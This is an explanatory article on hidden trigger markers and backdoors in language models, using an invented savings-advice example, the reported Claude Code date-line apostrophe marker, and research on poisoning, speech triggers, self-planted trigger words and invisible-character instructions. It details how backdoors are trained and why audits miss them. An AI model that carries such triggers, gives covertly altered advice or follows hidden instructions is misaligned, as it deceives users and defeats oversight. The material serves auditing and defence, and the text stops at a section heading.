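# Hidden trigger markers in prompts: how a language model can be made to give different advice, why debugging tools miss it, and how to audit for it

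## What a hidden trigger marker is

A hidden trigger marker is a string or character in a language model's input that changes the model's behaviour and that the people who use or maintain the system are unlikely to notice. It may be a rare phrase, or a punctuation mark that looks almost exactly like the usual one. Without the marker, the model answers normally. Security researchers have studied such triggers in neural networks for more than a decade. Language models add a difficulty because they often give advice, which can change considerably before anyone would call it wrong.

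In a hypothetical example with an invented bank and invented numbers, someone with $20,000 in savings asks a budgeting app, "Should I put this in an index fund or in a Fernhill Saver account?" The app adds the line "The customer's question:" above this and sends both to a language model. The model usually recommends the index fund when the apostrophe in the added line is an ordinary one. Replacing it with a look-alike character usually makes the model recommend Fernhill Saver instead, with sensible reasons about guaranteed interest. The customer never sees the added line. The version with the ordinary apostrophe is the clean prompt, and the version with the look-alike is the marked prompt.

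### The parts of the mechanism

Language models process text as tokens, short pieces that each have a number in a fixed list. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives the example "Quartz ledger:", which one small model's software splits into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon, using a list of 49,152 tokens. Two apostrophes that look identical to a person can be different characters, so they can reach the model as different tokens.

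How the model processes the tokens depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards institute NIST, defines a system prompt in its glossary as application-specific instructions that the developer supplies along with the input, typically before everything else. The app's line about the customer's question is part of a system prompt, and changing it does not change the weights.

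A backdoor is a rule that a model learns in training. It produces a chosen behaviour when a trigger is present and leaves other behaviour unchanged. The trigger is the input feature that activates the rule, and the payload is the behaviour that follows. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) gives an older example from image recognition, in which a sticker on a stop sign makes a classifier report a speed limit sign. In the savings example, the look-alike apostrophe is the trigger and the recommendation of Fernhill Saver is the payload. Security researchers usually assume that an attacker planted the rule, but the mechanism would be the same if the model's own provider had trained it in.

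Markers are only one kind of trigger. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, also lists combinations of strings that must all be present, and conditions with no fixed string, such as a topic or a sentence pattern. A person's voice can also be a trigger. Krčo and colleagues fine-tuned a speech recognition model, Whisper-medium, to output a chosen phrase whenever one speaker talked. The model output the phrase on 90.2% of that speaker's unseen recordings and on 1.7% of other people's. A written transcript does not record whose voice it was, so a developer could not find this trigger by searching the transcripts.

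Vassilev and colleagues add that, in practice, the trigger has to be rare in normal use. If ordinary apostrophes set off the Fernhill rule, nearly every customer would hear about Fernhill Saver, and somebody would ask why.

### Two numbers that describe a backdoor

Khilar built a backdoor with a payload that is easy to score. A small model learned to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. When "Quartz ledger:" came before the question, the model agreed with the user instead, saying for example that the capital of Peru is Quito. The attack success rate is the share of marked prompts on which the payload appears, and Khilar puts it near 1.00 for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of unmarked prompts that the model answers correctly. Khilar puts it at about 0.88 for these models, roughly what it would have been without the backdoor.

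For the savings example, suppose a tester writes the question in 200 different ways, puts the look-alike apostrophe in each, and gets a recommendation of Fernhill Saver 160 times:

attack success rate = 160 / 200 = 80%

Clean accuracy needs questions with a right answer, which the savings question lacks. So the tester also sends 500 clean questions that a calculator can settle, such as what a deposit at 4% interest is worth after ten years, and the model gets 450 right:

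clean accuracy = 450 / 500 = 90%

If the model also scored 90% before anyone fine-tuned it, an accuracy test gives no sign of the backdoor.

The 80% is harder to interpret than Khilar's figure. A model that has learned the capital of Peru should not answer Quito, but a model that hasn't been tampered with will sometimes recommend a savings account, and sometimes that is the right advice. Suppose the 200 questions, sent with ordinary apostrophes, produce 40 recommendations of Fernhill Saver. The clean rate is then 20%, and the marker accounts for the other 60 percentage points. When the payload is advice, an attack success rate means little without the clean rate.

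### Four places where the rule can sit

A backdoor in the strict sense is in the model's weights. But the customer would get the same advice if the rule "if marker, then different advice" were in the client or the serving layer instead. The client is the program on the user's machine that assembles the prompt and sends it. The serving layer is the provider's software between the incoming request and the model.

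| Place | The rule in the savings example | Who controls it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's code | The app finds the look-alike apostrophe and adds a request to favour Fernhill Saver | The app's maker | The maker, and anyone willing to take the program apart |
| Prompt text | A sentence in the system prompt tells the model to favour Fernhill Saver if the apostrophe is unusual | The developer, and sometimes the provider as well | The developer, for the developer's own part; customers seldom |
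| Serving layer | The provider's software spots the apostrophe, then rewrites the request or sends it to another model | The provider | The provider's staff |
| Weights | Fine-tuning has tied the apostrophe to the recommendation | Whoever trained or fine-tuned the model | Nobody, as text; people who hold the weights can analyse the numbers |

Client code is the easiest of the four to inspect, even when its makers ship it in a form that is hard to read. In *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, the pseudonymous developer Thereallo (2026) recovered a function from the installed program of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The function alters punctuation in a date line, and Thereallo also decoded the lists of web addresses it consults.

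Rules in the prompt text work well because models follow instructions. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what models do when a sponsor's interest conflicts with the user's. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated their experiments in *Just Ask for a Table*, mostly on newer models. In one experiment, the system prompt described the model as a booking assistant for a site with sponsoring airlines, and the user asked for a flight to Mumbai. The model could offer a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable one at $500 to $700. Ten open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, recommended the expensive flight in 46.9% of trials on average. Those prompts contained no hidden marker, and a developer who opened the system prompt would have seen the cause immediately.

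That holds only for the part the developer wrote. In August 2025, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 for the date through the API without supplying it, and the model answered correctly. The provider was evidently adding its own text to the prompt. A client's logs do not show text added after the request leaves the client. Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code, for example, list a setting that records full requests and responses, but it covers only what the client sends and receives.

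What software can do between the prompt and the answer is fairly well documented for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights. Fable 5 behaves differently because classifiers, programs that sort requests by subject, detect topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model then answers and the app notifies the user. The first version of the card, from June 9, 2026, also described a safeguard against work on rival frontier models that would reduce the quality of answers and would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Two days later, Anthropic changed it to a visible switch of model. These rules are triggered by a subject rather than a secret character, and nobody has suggested that they affect savings advice. They show that identical weights can give different answers because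 of software that only the provider can inspect.

People who run an open model themselves have no outside provider, but they do have a template, a small program that formats each conversation and comes in the same file as the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that a conditional rule in the template can cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average without changing the weights.

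The customer sees the same answer in all four cases, so finding that the apostrophe changes the advice would not show where the rule is. Searching the app's source code and finding nothing would rule out only the first row of the table.

### Why advice is a hard payload to notice

An index fund can lose value in a bad year, while an account with guaranteed interest, such as Fernhill Saver, cannot fall in the same way. Over twenty years, though, the fund will probably earn more. A competent adviser could recommend either, depending on when the customer needs the money, so a single recommendation of Fernhill Saver contains no error to catch.

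A chatbot's answers to the same question also vary a great deal without a marker. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) compared the products that several consumer chatbots recommended when asked each of 117 real shopping questions three times. It measured overlap by dividing the number of products two answers shared by the number of distinct products across both. ChatGPT's answers to the same question averaged 0.178, about the score of two three-product lists with one product in common. Google's Gemini averaged 0.287. The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because two names for the same phone were counted as two phones. Even so, ChatGPT's repeated answers differed from each other about as much as they differed from the summaries in Google Search.

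A moderate payload is hard to detect against that background. Suppose the marker raises recommendations of Fernhill Saver from 40% to 55%, a much smaller increase than in the example above. Across a million customers, those fifteen points would still be worth a lot of money to a bank. But a single recommendation is only about 1.4 times as likely with the marker as without it, so it is almost no evidence that the marker was present. A hundred answers with the marker and a hundred without would contain 55 and 40 recommendations on average, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in thirty.

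The people receiving the advice often fail to notice the steering too. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two randomised studies with 2,012 participants, in which chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored products, largely without the shoppers noticing. The researchers suspect that people saw the "Sponsored" labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's arguments. Shoppers who missed the persuasion despite these labels would be unlikely to notice it without them.

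Counting recommendations also requires deciding which answers qualify. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) treats a product as endorsed even when the answer adds a generic caution, so "consider Fernhill Saver, but check the terms" counts. Answers that send the customer to established alternatives are not counted as endorsements. Ignoring generic cautions seems right for savings advice, where almost every answer ends in one. Scoring can still go wrong, as it did when Maier and colleagues had another model judge each answer. Their first attempt put the sponsored rate at 4.7%, where the original study implied about 65%, because the judge had reached its text limit before giving a verdict and the software recorded every case as unclear.

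### Reporting, switching and ordinary sensitivity to wording

Some markers are meant to pass information to the provider and have no effect on the answer. The Claude Code date line appears to be one of these. Its punctuation depends on the machine's time zone and the address to which the client sends requests. Thereallo guessed that Anthropic wanted to detect resellers and attempts to copy its models. In the code Thereallo published, the client writes a signal into the prompt, but nothing in that code alters the advice.

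In the savings example, a reporting apostrophe might show the provider that the customer arrived through a partner's website. The model would recommend Fernhill Saver 20% of the time with or without it. If the apostrophe were a trigger, the two rates would differ, at 20% and 80%. The same character could be used for either purpose, and in principle for both at once, because a marker in the prompt passes through the model either way. Reading the client code can show that a marker exists and what it encodes, but finding out whether it changes the advice requires comparing answers or examining the serving layer and the weights.

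A model's advice can change sharply without a backdoor. Maier and colleagues found that a thirty-token user request for a neutral comparison table first cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% across the ten open-weight models. Few backdoors would produce a larger change, but no backdoor is needed to explain this one because the models acted on the meaning of the request. Answers also drift over time. The same researchers measured a sponsored rate of 45% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the earlier study implied about 71%. They think the most likely reason is that OpenAI had changed the model behind the name.

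An apostrophe has no bearing on where to keep $20,000, so a large effect from one would be suspicious. It wouldn't prove that the model has a trained trigger, because meaningless changes to a prompt can also change the output of a model without one. A trained trigger should shift the advice towards the same product across many questions, and another odd character in the same position should have much less effect. If any unusual apostrophe shifts the advice about equally, or if the direction changes with the phrasing, ordinary sensitivity to small input changes is the better explanation.

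## How markers get into a prompt and how a model reads them

The marker in Claude Code's date line is unusually well documented because the code that wrote it ran on users' own machines. Reddit user LegitMichel777 found it while searching the program file of version 2.1.196 for a way to restore a disabled feature, and posted about it on June 30, 2026. Clubic's *Du code secret et des marqueurs cachés* (2026) reports that Thereallo independently confirmed it the same day.

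### The check behind the date line

Claude Code gives the model some background at the start of a session, including the line "Today's date is 2026-06-30." The program normally sends its requests straight to Anthropic, but the user can change the ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL setting to send them to another address, such as a company gateway, a service that resells access to Claude, or another firm's model. If the setting is empty or holds Anthropic's address, the date line keeps its normal form, even on a computer in China.

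For any other address, the function that Thereallo recovered runs three yes-or-no tests. It checks whether the computer's time zone is Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, whether the hostname (the part of the address that names the server) ends with a domain on a list, and whether the hostname contains any of eleven keywords.

The developer Vincent Schmalbach independently reproduced the check and counted 147 entries in its domain list (*Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, 2026). They include Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance, along with many services whose names suggest that they pass requests on to Claude. The first entry is "cn", so every hostname under China's national domain matches. The keywords are mostly the names of Chinese AI developers and their cloud services, such as "deepseek", "moonshot" and "zhipu". One of them, "xaminim", is "minimax" backwards. Anthropic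 had scrambled both lists in a way that was easy to undo but kept the names out of a plain text search of the program.

The two hostname tests together choose the apostrophe in "Today's":

| Hostname matches | Apostrophe | Unicode number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither list | ' | U+0027 | A company gateway with an unlisted name |
| Domain list only | ’ | U+2019 | A listed reseller |
| Keyword list only | ʼ | U+02BC | DeepSeek's API address, which ends in .com |
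| Both lists | ʹ | U+02B9 | A DeepSeek address ending in .cn |

The time zone test chooses the date separator. Outside China the date stays 2026-06-30, and inside China it becomes 2026/06/30. Any apostrophe can appear with either separator, which gives eight possible lines:

4 × 2 = 8 = 2³

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The date line carries three bits, one for each test, which can distinguish eight cases. For example, a developer in Shanghai whose gateway has an unlisted name would send a date line with an ordinary apostrophe and slashes.

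When all three checks are negative, the text is the same as for a direct connection to Anthropic. This weakens one of Thereallo's complaints, that the feature mostly punishes developers with unusual but legitimate setups. For example, a research proxy in Berlin with an unlisted name does not change the date line. The marker appeared only for people who were in a Chinese time zone or used an address on the lists. Some of them surely had legitimate reasons too, but the marked group is much narrower than everyone with a custom address.

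Several commenters were puzzled that Anthropic would mark requests sent to somebody else's server. The marker reaches Anthropic only if whoever runs that server forwards the prompt to Claude with the date line intact. A reseller has to forward the request in some form, since its customers are paying for Claude's answers. An AI company that wanted Claude's answers as training data could do the same and keep a copy of each exchange. A marked line arriving at Anthropic would show that the request had probably come through an intermediary, and roughly what kind. Schmalbach ran the check on a local machine and captured no live traffic, so the reproduction does not show how often marked lines reached Anthropic.

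### Anthropic's explanation and the dispute

Schmalbach also compared releases and found that version 2.1.90 writes a plain date line, 2.1.91 contains the check, and 2.1.196 still contains it under different function names. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* dates version 2.1.91 to April 2, 2026, so the check was in public releases for nearly three months before anyone wrote about it. The release notes did not mention the check.

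Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, responded on X that the check was "an experiment we launched in March", meant to stop unauthorised resellers from abusing accounts and to protect against distillation. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that AI companies routinely distil their own models, but accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The keyword list contains the names of all three companies.

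Shihipar said the team had since introduced stronger protections, had been meaning to remove the check for a while, and would remove it in "tomorrow's release". 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 回应 Claude Code 暗藏代码检测中国用户*, dates that release to July 2, while 屠 (2026), in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码*, dates it to July 1. The two may have counted "tomorrow" from different days, because late on June 30 in the United States was already July 1 in China. Both dates come from Shihipar's announcement, not from an inspection of the new version. 屠 also points out that Anthropic did not dispute the technical findings or explain why it had kept the check secret.

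The critics objected mainly to the secrecy. LegitMichel777 called it "a fundamental violation of user trust", given that Claude Code can read a user's files and run commands. Thereallo did not consider the feature malicious, but thought hiding it made Anthropic's other privacy promises harder to believe. Thereallo would have preferred a documented data field or a line in the release notes. Schmalbach accepted that Anthropic has good reason to look for resellers and shared accounts, and preferred the label "covert route fingerprinting" to the Reddit post's "spyware".

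Some commenters defended Anthropic, arguing that three bits about a connection are not much personal information. The code that Thereallo published shows that the same block of background text can include the user's email address in plain words. The commenters also argued that a reseller could delete an openly labelled field. That seems right, and it is a serious problem for Thereallo's proposal, but it is a weaker defence of telling users nothing. Schmalbach suggested telling users that prompts may include routing information. Anthropic could have done that without revealing which character carried the information, though even this would have warned resellers to start looking.

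The two sides also disagreed about whether the marker could have worked. Thereallo considered it useless against a serious adversary, who could change the hostname or time zone, or alter the program. Some commenters replied that any new release can contain a new marker, so an adversary has to check every release, and a single employee who updates too early can expose the operation. Few resellers could have known what to change before June 30, so the marker probably caught some of them.

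On July 3, AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026) reported, citing a person familiar with the order, that Alibaba had banned Claude Code at work. Alibaba had listed the tool as "high-risk" software, according to Shen (2026), in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, and The Decoder notes that Anthropic had previously accused Alibaba of unauthorised distillation.

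### Why commenters feared altered answers

The date line carried information about users' connections. Nothing published shows that Anthropic trained a model to answer differently because of it, or that Anthropic's serving layer changed the answers to marked requests.

Some commenters suspected it anyway. One was willing to bet that Anthropic was already degrading the answers to matching requests, or at least considering it. Another worried that an AI company could give subtly flawed advice to people whose plans it disliked. They had some grounds for suspicion. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had described the undisclosed safeguard in Fable 5, which would have lowered the quality of answers about building rival models. The targets were similar, and the marker was already in text that the model reads. Anthropic could have turned the marker into a trigger by fine-tuning the model, without changing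 the client.

A company could give resellers worse answers without training the model to do so, though. A rule in the serving layer would be easier to build, test and switch off. Shihipar's explanation requires even less, since a program could read the date line and flag the account without affecting the answer. The statements that The Decoder quotes give the marker's purpose but not what Anthropic did when it received one. There is still reason to be suspicious about how Anthropic treated marked requests, but a rule trained into the weights is the least likely of these explanations.

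### From an apostrophe to tokens

Whatever Anthropic did with the date line, a model that received it could tell the versions apart. Unicode, the standard catalogue of characters, gives each character a number, which people usually write in hexadecimal after "U+". An encoding called UTF-8 turns each number into one or more bytes. These are the bytes of the word "Today's" with each of the four apostrophes:

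```
Today's   54 6F 64 61 79 27 73
Today’s   54 6F 64 61 79 E2 80 99 73
Todayʼs   54 6F 64 61 79 CA BC 73
Todayʹs   54 6F 64 61 79 CA B9 73
```

The letters have the same bytes in every row. The ordinary apostrophe takes one byte, 27, because UTF-8 reserves single bytes for the first 128 characters, which cover basic English text. Characters from there up to U+07FF take two bytes. The number 02BC, for example, is 01010111100 in binary. UTF-8 puts the first five digits after the prefix 110 and the last six after the prefix 10:

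110 01010 = CA

10 111100 = BC

U+02B9 and U+02BC differ only in their last six binary digits, so they share their first byte. U+2019 is a larger number, so it needs three bytes.

The date separators are simpler. The hyphen (2D) and the slash (2F) look different, but both are normal ways to write a date, so a reader who notices the slashes has no reason to suspect a marker.

A tokeniser then converts the text to tokens. Many tokenisers start from single bytes and repeatedly join the most frequent sequences in a large sample of text, so common sequences become single tokens and rare ones stay in pieces. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with a public token list, has one token for an ordinary apostrophe followed by "s". With the curly apostrophe, U+2019, the same ending takes three tokens, two for the apostrophe and one for the letter. Unicode classes the other two look-alikes as letters rather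 than punctuation, so a tokeniser that first separates words from punctuation does not split "Todayʼs" at that step.

Claude's tokeniser may divide these characters differently. But if it can recover the exact original text from its tokens, two different texts cannot produce the same tokens. The difference then disappears only if software cleans the text before the model receives it.

Each token number selects a list of numbers from the model's weights, and the layers of the network combine these lists as they process the prompt. A different apostrophe near the beginning can therefore influence an answer thousands of tokens later. Normally it has very little influence, because web pages and books contain both straight and curly apostrophes with the same meaning, so ordinary training does little to make a model treat them differently.

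A curly apostrophe alone is too common to make a good trigger, because word processors insert it automatically. A program that always writes the same sentence avoids this problem, because the rule can depend on both the character and its position.

### Other kinds of marker and trigger

Triggers can come from client software, the user, a document that the model reads, or the model's own earlier answers.

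| Form | Example | Who or what can put it in the input | What a written record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare phrase | "Quartz ledger:" | A user, a developer, or the writer of a document | The phrase |
| Look-alike character | U+02BC in the date line | The client, or other software that edits the prompt | What seems to be a normal apostrophe |
| Invisible character | A zero-width space | Anyone whose text the model reads | Nothing, in most displays |
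| Topic | A question about cybersecurity | The user, by asking | An ordinary question |
| Speaker's identity | One person's voice | The speaker, by talking | The words without the voice |
| Word in an earlier answer | "dormant" | The model | An ordinary word |

A trigger phrase has to be rare enough not to come up by accident, but an attacker may also want it to arise naturally. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, measured this trade-off in three collections of chatbot conversations by counting the share of rounds (a message and its reply) that contained a given word. "The" appeared in more than 93% of rounds in every collection. "Petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, appeared in fewer than 1 in 10,000, but it is difficult to get a model to use the word without asking for it directly. They chose "dormant", which appeared in between 2 and 19 rounds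 per 10,000 and fits conversations about volcanoes, seeds or bank accounts.

Invisible characters can carry much longer messages. Grasso's *Reverse CAPTCHA* describes two methods. One uses two zero-width characters as the zeros and ones of a binary code. The other replaces each printable character on an English keyboard with a counterpart from a range of Unicode characters that most software does not display. Both methods can hide a whole sentence in a normal-looking email or web page, and a model that reads either one receives the hidden characters as tokens.

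Grasso also summarises a February 2026 evaluation by Marcus Graves, which tested whether five models from two providers would follow instructions hidden in this way. Across 8,308 outputs, the models complied much more often when they could use tools. The largest effect, a Cohen's h of 1.37, is equivalent to a rise in compliance from 10% to 71%. OpenAI's models responded more to the zero-width code and Anthropic's to the undisplayed characters. The models decoded a message and acted on its meaning, which required no backdoor. A trained trigger, by contrast, could be a single invisible character with no meaning.

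Zhang and colleagues cite earlier backdoors triggered by the number of turns so far or the length of the input, rather than by a string or a topic.

### A speaker's voice

The speech backdoor that Krčo and colleagues built to output a fixed phrase also worked with a payload closer to altered advice, though less reliably. They trained Whisper-medium to reverse the meaning of sentences spoken by the actress Judi Dench, by adding or removing "not", and to transcribe everything else normally. On recordings not used in training, the model made the intended change in 35.0% of her clips where one was possible, and in 1.6% of other speakers' clips. The original model's rates were 3.4% and 0.0%.

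A customer of a voice-operated savings app might say "I don't want to lock my money away", but the advising model would receive "I do want to lock my money away". The model, which nobody had altered, would recommend a fixed-term account, a sensible answer to the sentence it received.

The success rate is far below the 90.2% for the fixed phrase, presumably because the model has to work out a different edit for each sentence. The training also damaged ordinary transcription, raising the word error rate on FLEURS, a standard set of test recordings, from 6.7% to 19.7%. Someone who compared transcription quality before and after training would notice the damage, but not that the model was reversing one person's sentences.

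The fixed phrase also worked less well with other voices. With four more actors, it worked in 49.9% to 67.7% of their clips. Limiting Dench's recordings to telephone frequencies cut her rate to 53.2%, though the rate varied widely between training runs.

Whisper retains information about who is speaking, even though transcription doesn't require it. Krčo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of Whisper's encoder, the part that converts sound into internal numbers. The classifier distinguished Dench from other speakers with about 98% accuracy, even when they had not first trained the encoder to tell speakers apart. Fine-tuning could therefore attach a payload to a distinction already present in the encoder's output.

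In another experiment, the speech model ended Dench's transcripts with an instruction to transfer $5,000. Whisper-medium did this for 93.2% of her clips. The researchers then gave samples of these transcripts to unmodified AI agents in a simulated bank. The agents made the transfer in 47.9% of cases for Claude Haiku and up to 82.3% for Claude Opus. Dench's voice was a trigger only for the speech model. The agents received an ordinary written instruction, which a developer could have read in the agent's log without learning where it came from.

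### A word from the model's own answer

A chatbot usually receives the whole conversation again with each new message, including its own earlier answers. Zhang and colleagues used this to get a trigger into the prompt without the user typing it. A harmless question led the model to use the trigger word, "dormant", in its answer. When the user's next message was a harmful request, the backdoored model complied instead of refusing.

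They fine-tuned four open models on 1,000 examples each. In the smallest attack, 5% of the examples combined the trigger with a harmful answer. The models complied with 83.8% to 100% of harmful requests once the word "dormant" had appeared, but refused 98% to 100% after an ordinary first turn without it. Some of these percentages come from few requests. The lowest compliance rate, 83.8% for DeepSeek-R1, is consistent with 31 of 37.

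The success rates also leave out the conversations in which the word never came up. At the 5% level, the first question produced "dormant" in only 22% of cases for Gemma and 60% for Llama 2. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attempts that would succeed from start to finish:

Gemma: 22% × 100% = 22%

Llama 2: 60% × 93.75% ≈ 56%

Zhang and colleagues chose these questions partly to study what happens when a question fails to produce the word, and report that stronger questions produce it nearly every time. When a question meant to produce "dormant" did not, Gemma still complied with about 17% of the harmful requests that followed, compared with 1% after an ordinary first turn. The model had apparently learned to respond to the surrounding subject matter as well as to the word.

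To isolate the effect of "dormant", the researchers compared 100 pairs of conversations in Llama 2. Within each pair, the user's messages were identical, and the model's earlier answer differed only in whether it contained "dormant" or a neutral word such as "serene". The researchers measured how strongly the model's internal activity pointed in a direction associated with refusing. This measure was lower after "dormant" in 95 pairs, but the average fell only from 71.04 to 67.89.

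In these experiments, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. Nobody has shown the same method changing financial advice. In a banking app, though, the word "dormant" would come up without an attacker's prompting. For example, a customer asks about an account that has been unused for years, the model calls it dormant, and the customer then asks where to put the money. Zhang and colleagues mostly tested two-turn conversations, with the trigger in the answer just before the harmful request. They left open how well the method would work after a longer gap.

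## How training ties different advice to a marker

Ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to recommend Fernhill Saver when a prompt contains a look-alike apostrophe. Each training example pairs a prompt with an answer, and training makes many small changes to the weights that make the model more likely to give that answer to that prompt. The examples would not mention a rule about apostrophes. Most would pair clean prompts with ordinary advice, and a small share would pair marked prompts with recommendations of Fernhill Saver.

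### The training objective

Training lowers a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the answers in its examples. For a mixture of clean and marked examples, the loss is:

L = −(1 − r) E[log p(y | x)] − r E[log p(y* | x + m)]

| Symbol | Meaning | In the savings example |
|---|---|---|
| x | A clean prompt | The savings question with an ordinary apostrophe |
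| y | The ordinary answer | Advice that usually favours the index fund |
| m | The marker | The look-alike apostrophe |
| x + m | The prompt with the marker | The same question with the look-alike |
| y* | The altered answer | A recommendation of Fernhill Saver |
| p(y \| x) | The probability the model gives to answer y after prompt x | How likely the model is to give that advice |
| E[ ] | The average over the examples of that type | The average over all clean, or all marked, examples |
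| r | The share of examples with the marker | 0.05, if 50 examples in 1,000 have it |

With natural logarithms, an answer with probability 0.9 contributes about 0.1 to the average, and an answer with probability 0.01 contributes about 4.6. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms.

The effect of minimising the loss is easier to see if we treat each answer as only a choice between the two products. Suppose 190 of 950 clean examples (20%) recommend Fernhill Saver and the rest recommend the index fund. Another 50 examples contain the marker, and all recommend Fernhill Saver.

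| Model | Fernhill Saver after a clean prompt | Fernhill Saver after a marked prompt | Loss from clean examples | Loss from marked examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 20% | 20% | 0.4754 | 0.0805 | 0.5559 |
| Fine-tuned, ignores the marker | 24% | 24% | 0.4797 | 0.0714 | 0.5511 |
| Fine-tuned, uses the marker | 20% | 100% | 0.4754 | 0 | 0.4754 |

A model that ignores the marker has to use one rate for every prompt. The best single rate is 240 in 1,000, or 24%, which fits the clean examples slightly worse than before. If the model uses the marker, it can fit both groups as well as possible. Its loss on the clean examples is then exactly what it was before fine-tuning, so a test of clean accuracy shows no change.

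The model can learn such a rule because it receives the marker as different tokens from the ordinary text it resembles. A change to the weights that favours Fernhill Saver after every prompt lowers the loss on the 50 examples with the marker but raises it on most of the other 950, while a change that acts only when the look-alike's tokens are present lowers the loss on the 50 without raising it on the others. Over many updates, the changes that depend on the marker accumulate, and those that apply to every prompt largely cancel out. Models learn harmless conditional behaviour, such as answering a French question in French, in the same way.

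The formula covers only the kinds of prompt in the training set, so it does not determine how the model responds to other odd apostrophes. Real training may also stop well short of the minimum. Counterexamples help narrow the rule. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour one politician under narrow conditions. Without counterexamples, the share of near-miss conversations that the models handled normally fell from 98.5% to 78%.

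### How many marked examples it takes

Because r is a share, a model that trains on more clean text might seem harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). In the main runs, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on about 260 billion tokens.

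The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each began like a normal document and continued with a trigger and random tokens. A model with a working backdoor would produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and treated an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size.

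The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, a tiny part of the largest model's training text:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

For the smallest model, the share was 0.0035%, more than twenty times as high, and the backdoor worked about equally well.

This may be because the conditional rule has the lowest loss for any r above zero, so adding clean text does not change which rule fits best. The model still needs enough updates toward that rule, and how many it gets depends on the number of poisoned documents it trains on. Souly and colleagues suspect something similar, because poisoned examples were less effective when many of them shared a single update.

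The same pattern appeared when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate.

None of these payloads was advice, and gibberish is much simpler than a persuasive case for Fernhill Saver. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex policy in a frontier model. Souly and colleagues also left open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. But a model that gives financial advice can already argue for a savings account, so it would only have to learn when to do so.

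Two follow-ups in 2026 used more complicated payloads. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to work as a software agent that sent the user's credentials to an outside server when the system date was in 2026. In 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of marked prompts. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, however much clean data it had, and success became common from about 1,000. Chance played a large part near the threshold. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

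The clean examples kept the model from applying the rule to prompts without the marker. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on at most 2% of clean prompts, compared with only 7 of 27 when there were fewer. A Fernhill backdoor trained with fewer clean examples than poisoned ones would be much easier to notice.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of general text. They used clean data for all the later stages that turn the model into an agent. Two triggers were meant to make the model issue a command that would download and run an attacker's program. One trigger was a string of rare characters, and the other was any file path containing the word "anthropic".

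Poisoned text made up 0.1% of the first-stage data, or about 500,000 documents. The largest model, again with 4 billion parameters, produced the command for 92.7% of prompts containing such a path. A model with 0.6 billion parameters did so for 13.1%. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so these rates are higher than ordinary attack success rates. By the same measure, the rare string worked on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model. When the researchers reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, though that figure comes from a single training run.

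The figure of 250 documents is not a general threshold, because even ten times as many produced only a very weak backdoor in an experiment with a harder payload and realistic later training. None of these experiments measured how many examples it would take to change financial advice.

### Sleeper Agents and the attempt to train a backdoor away

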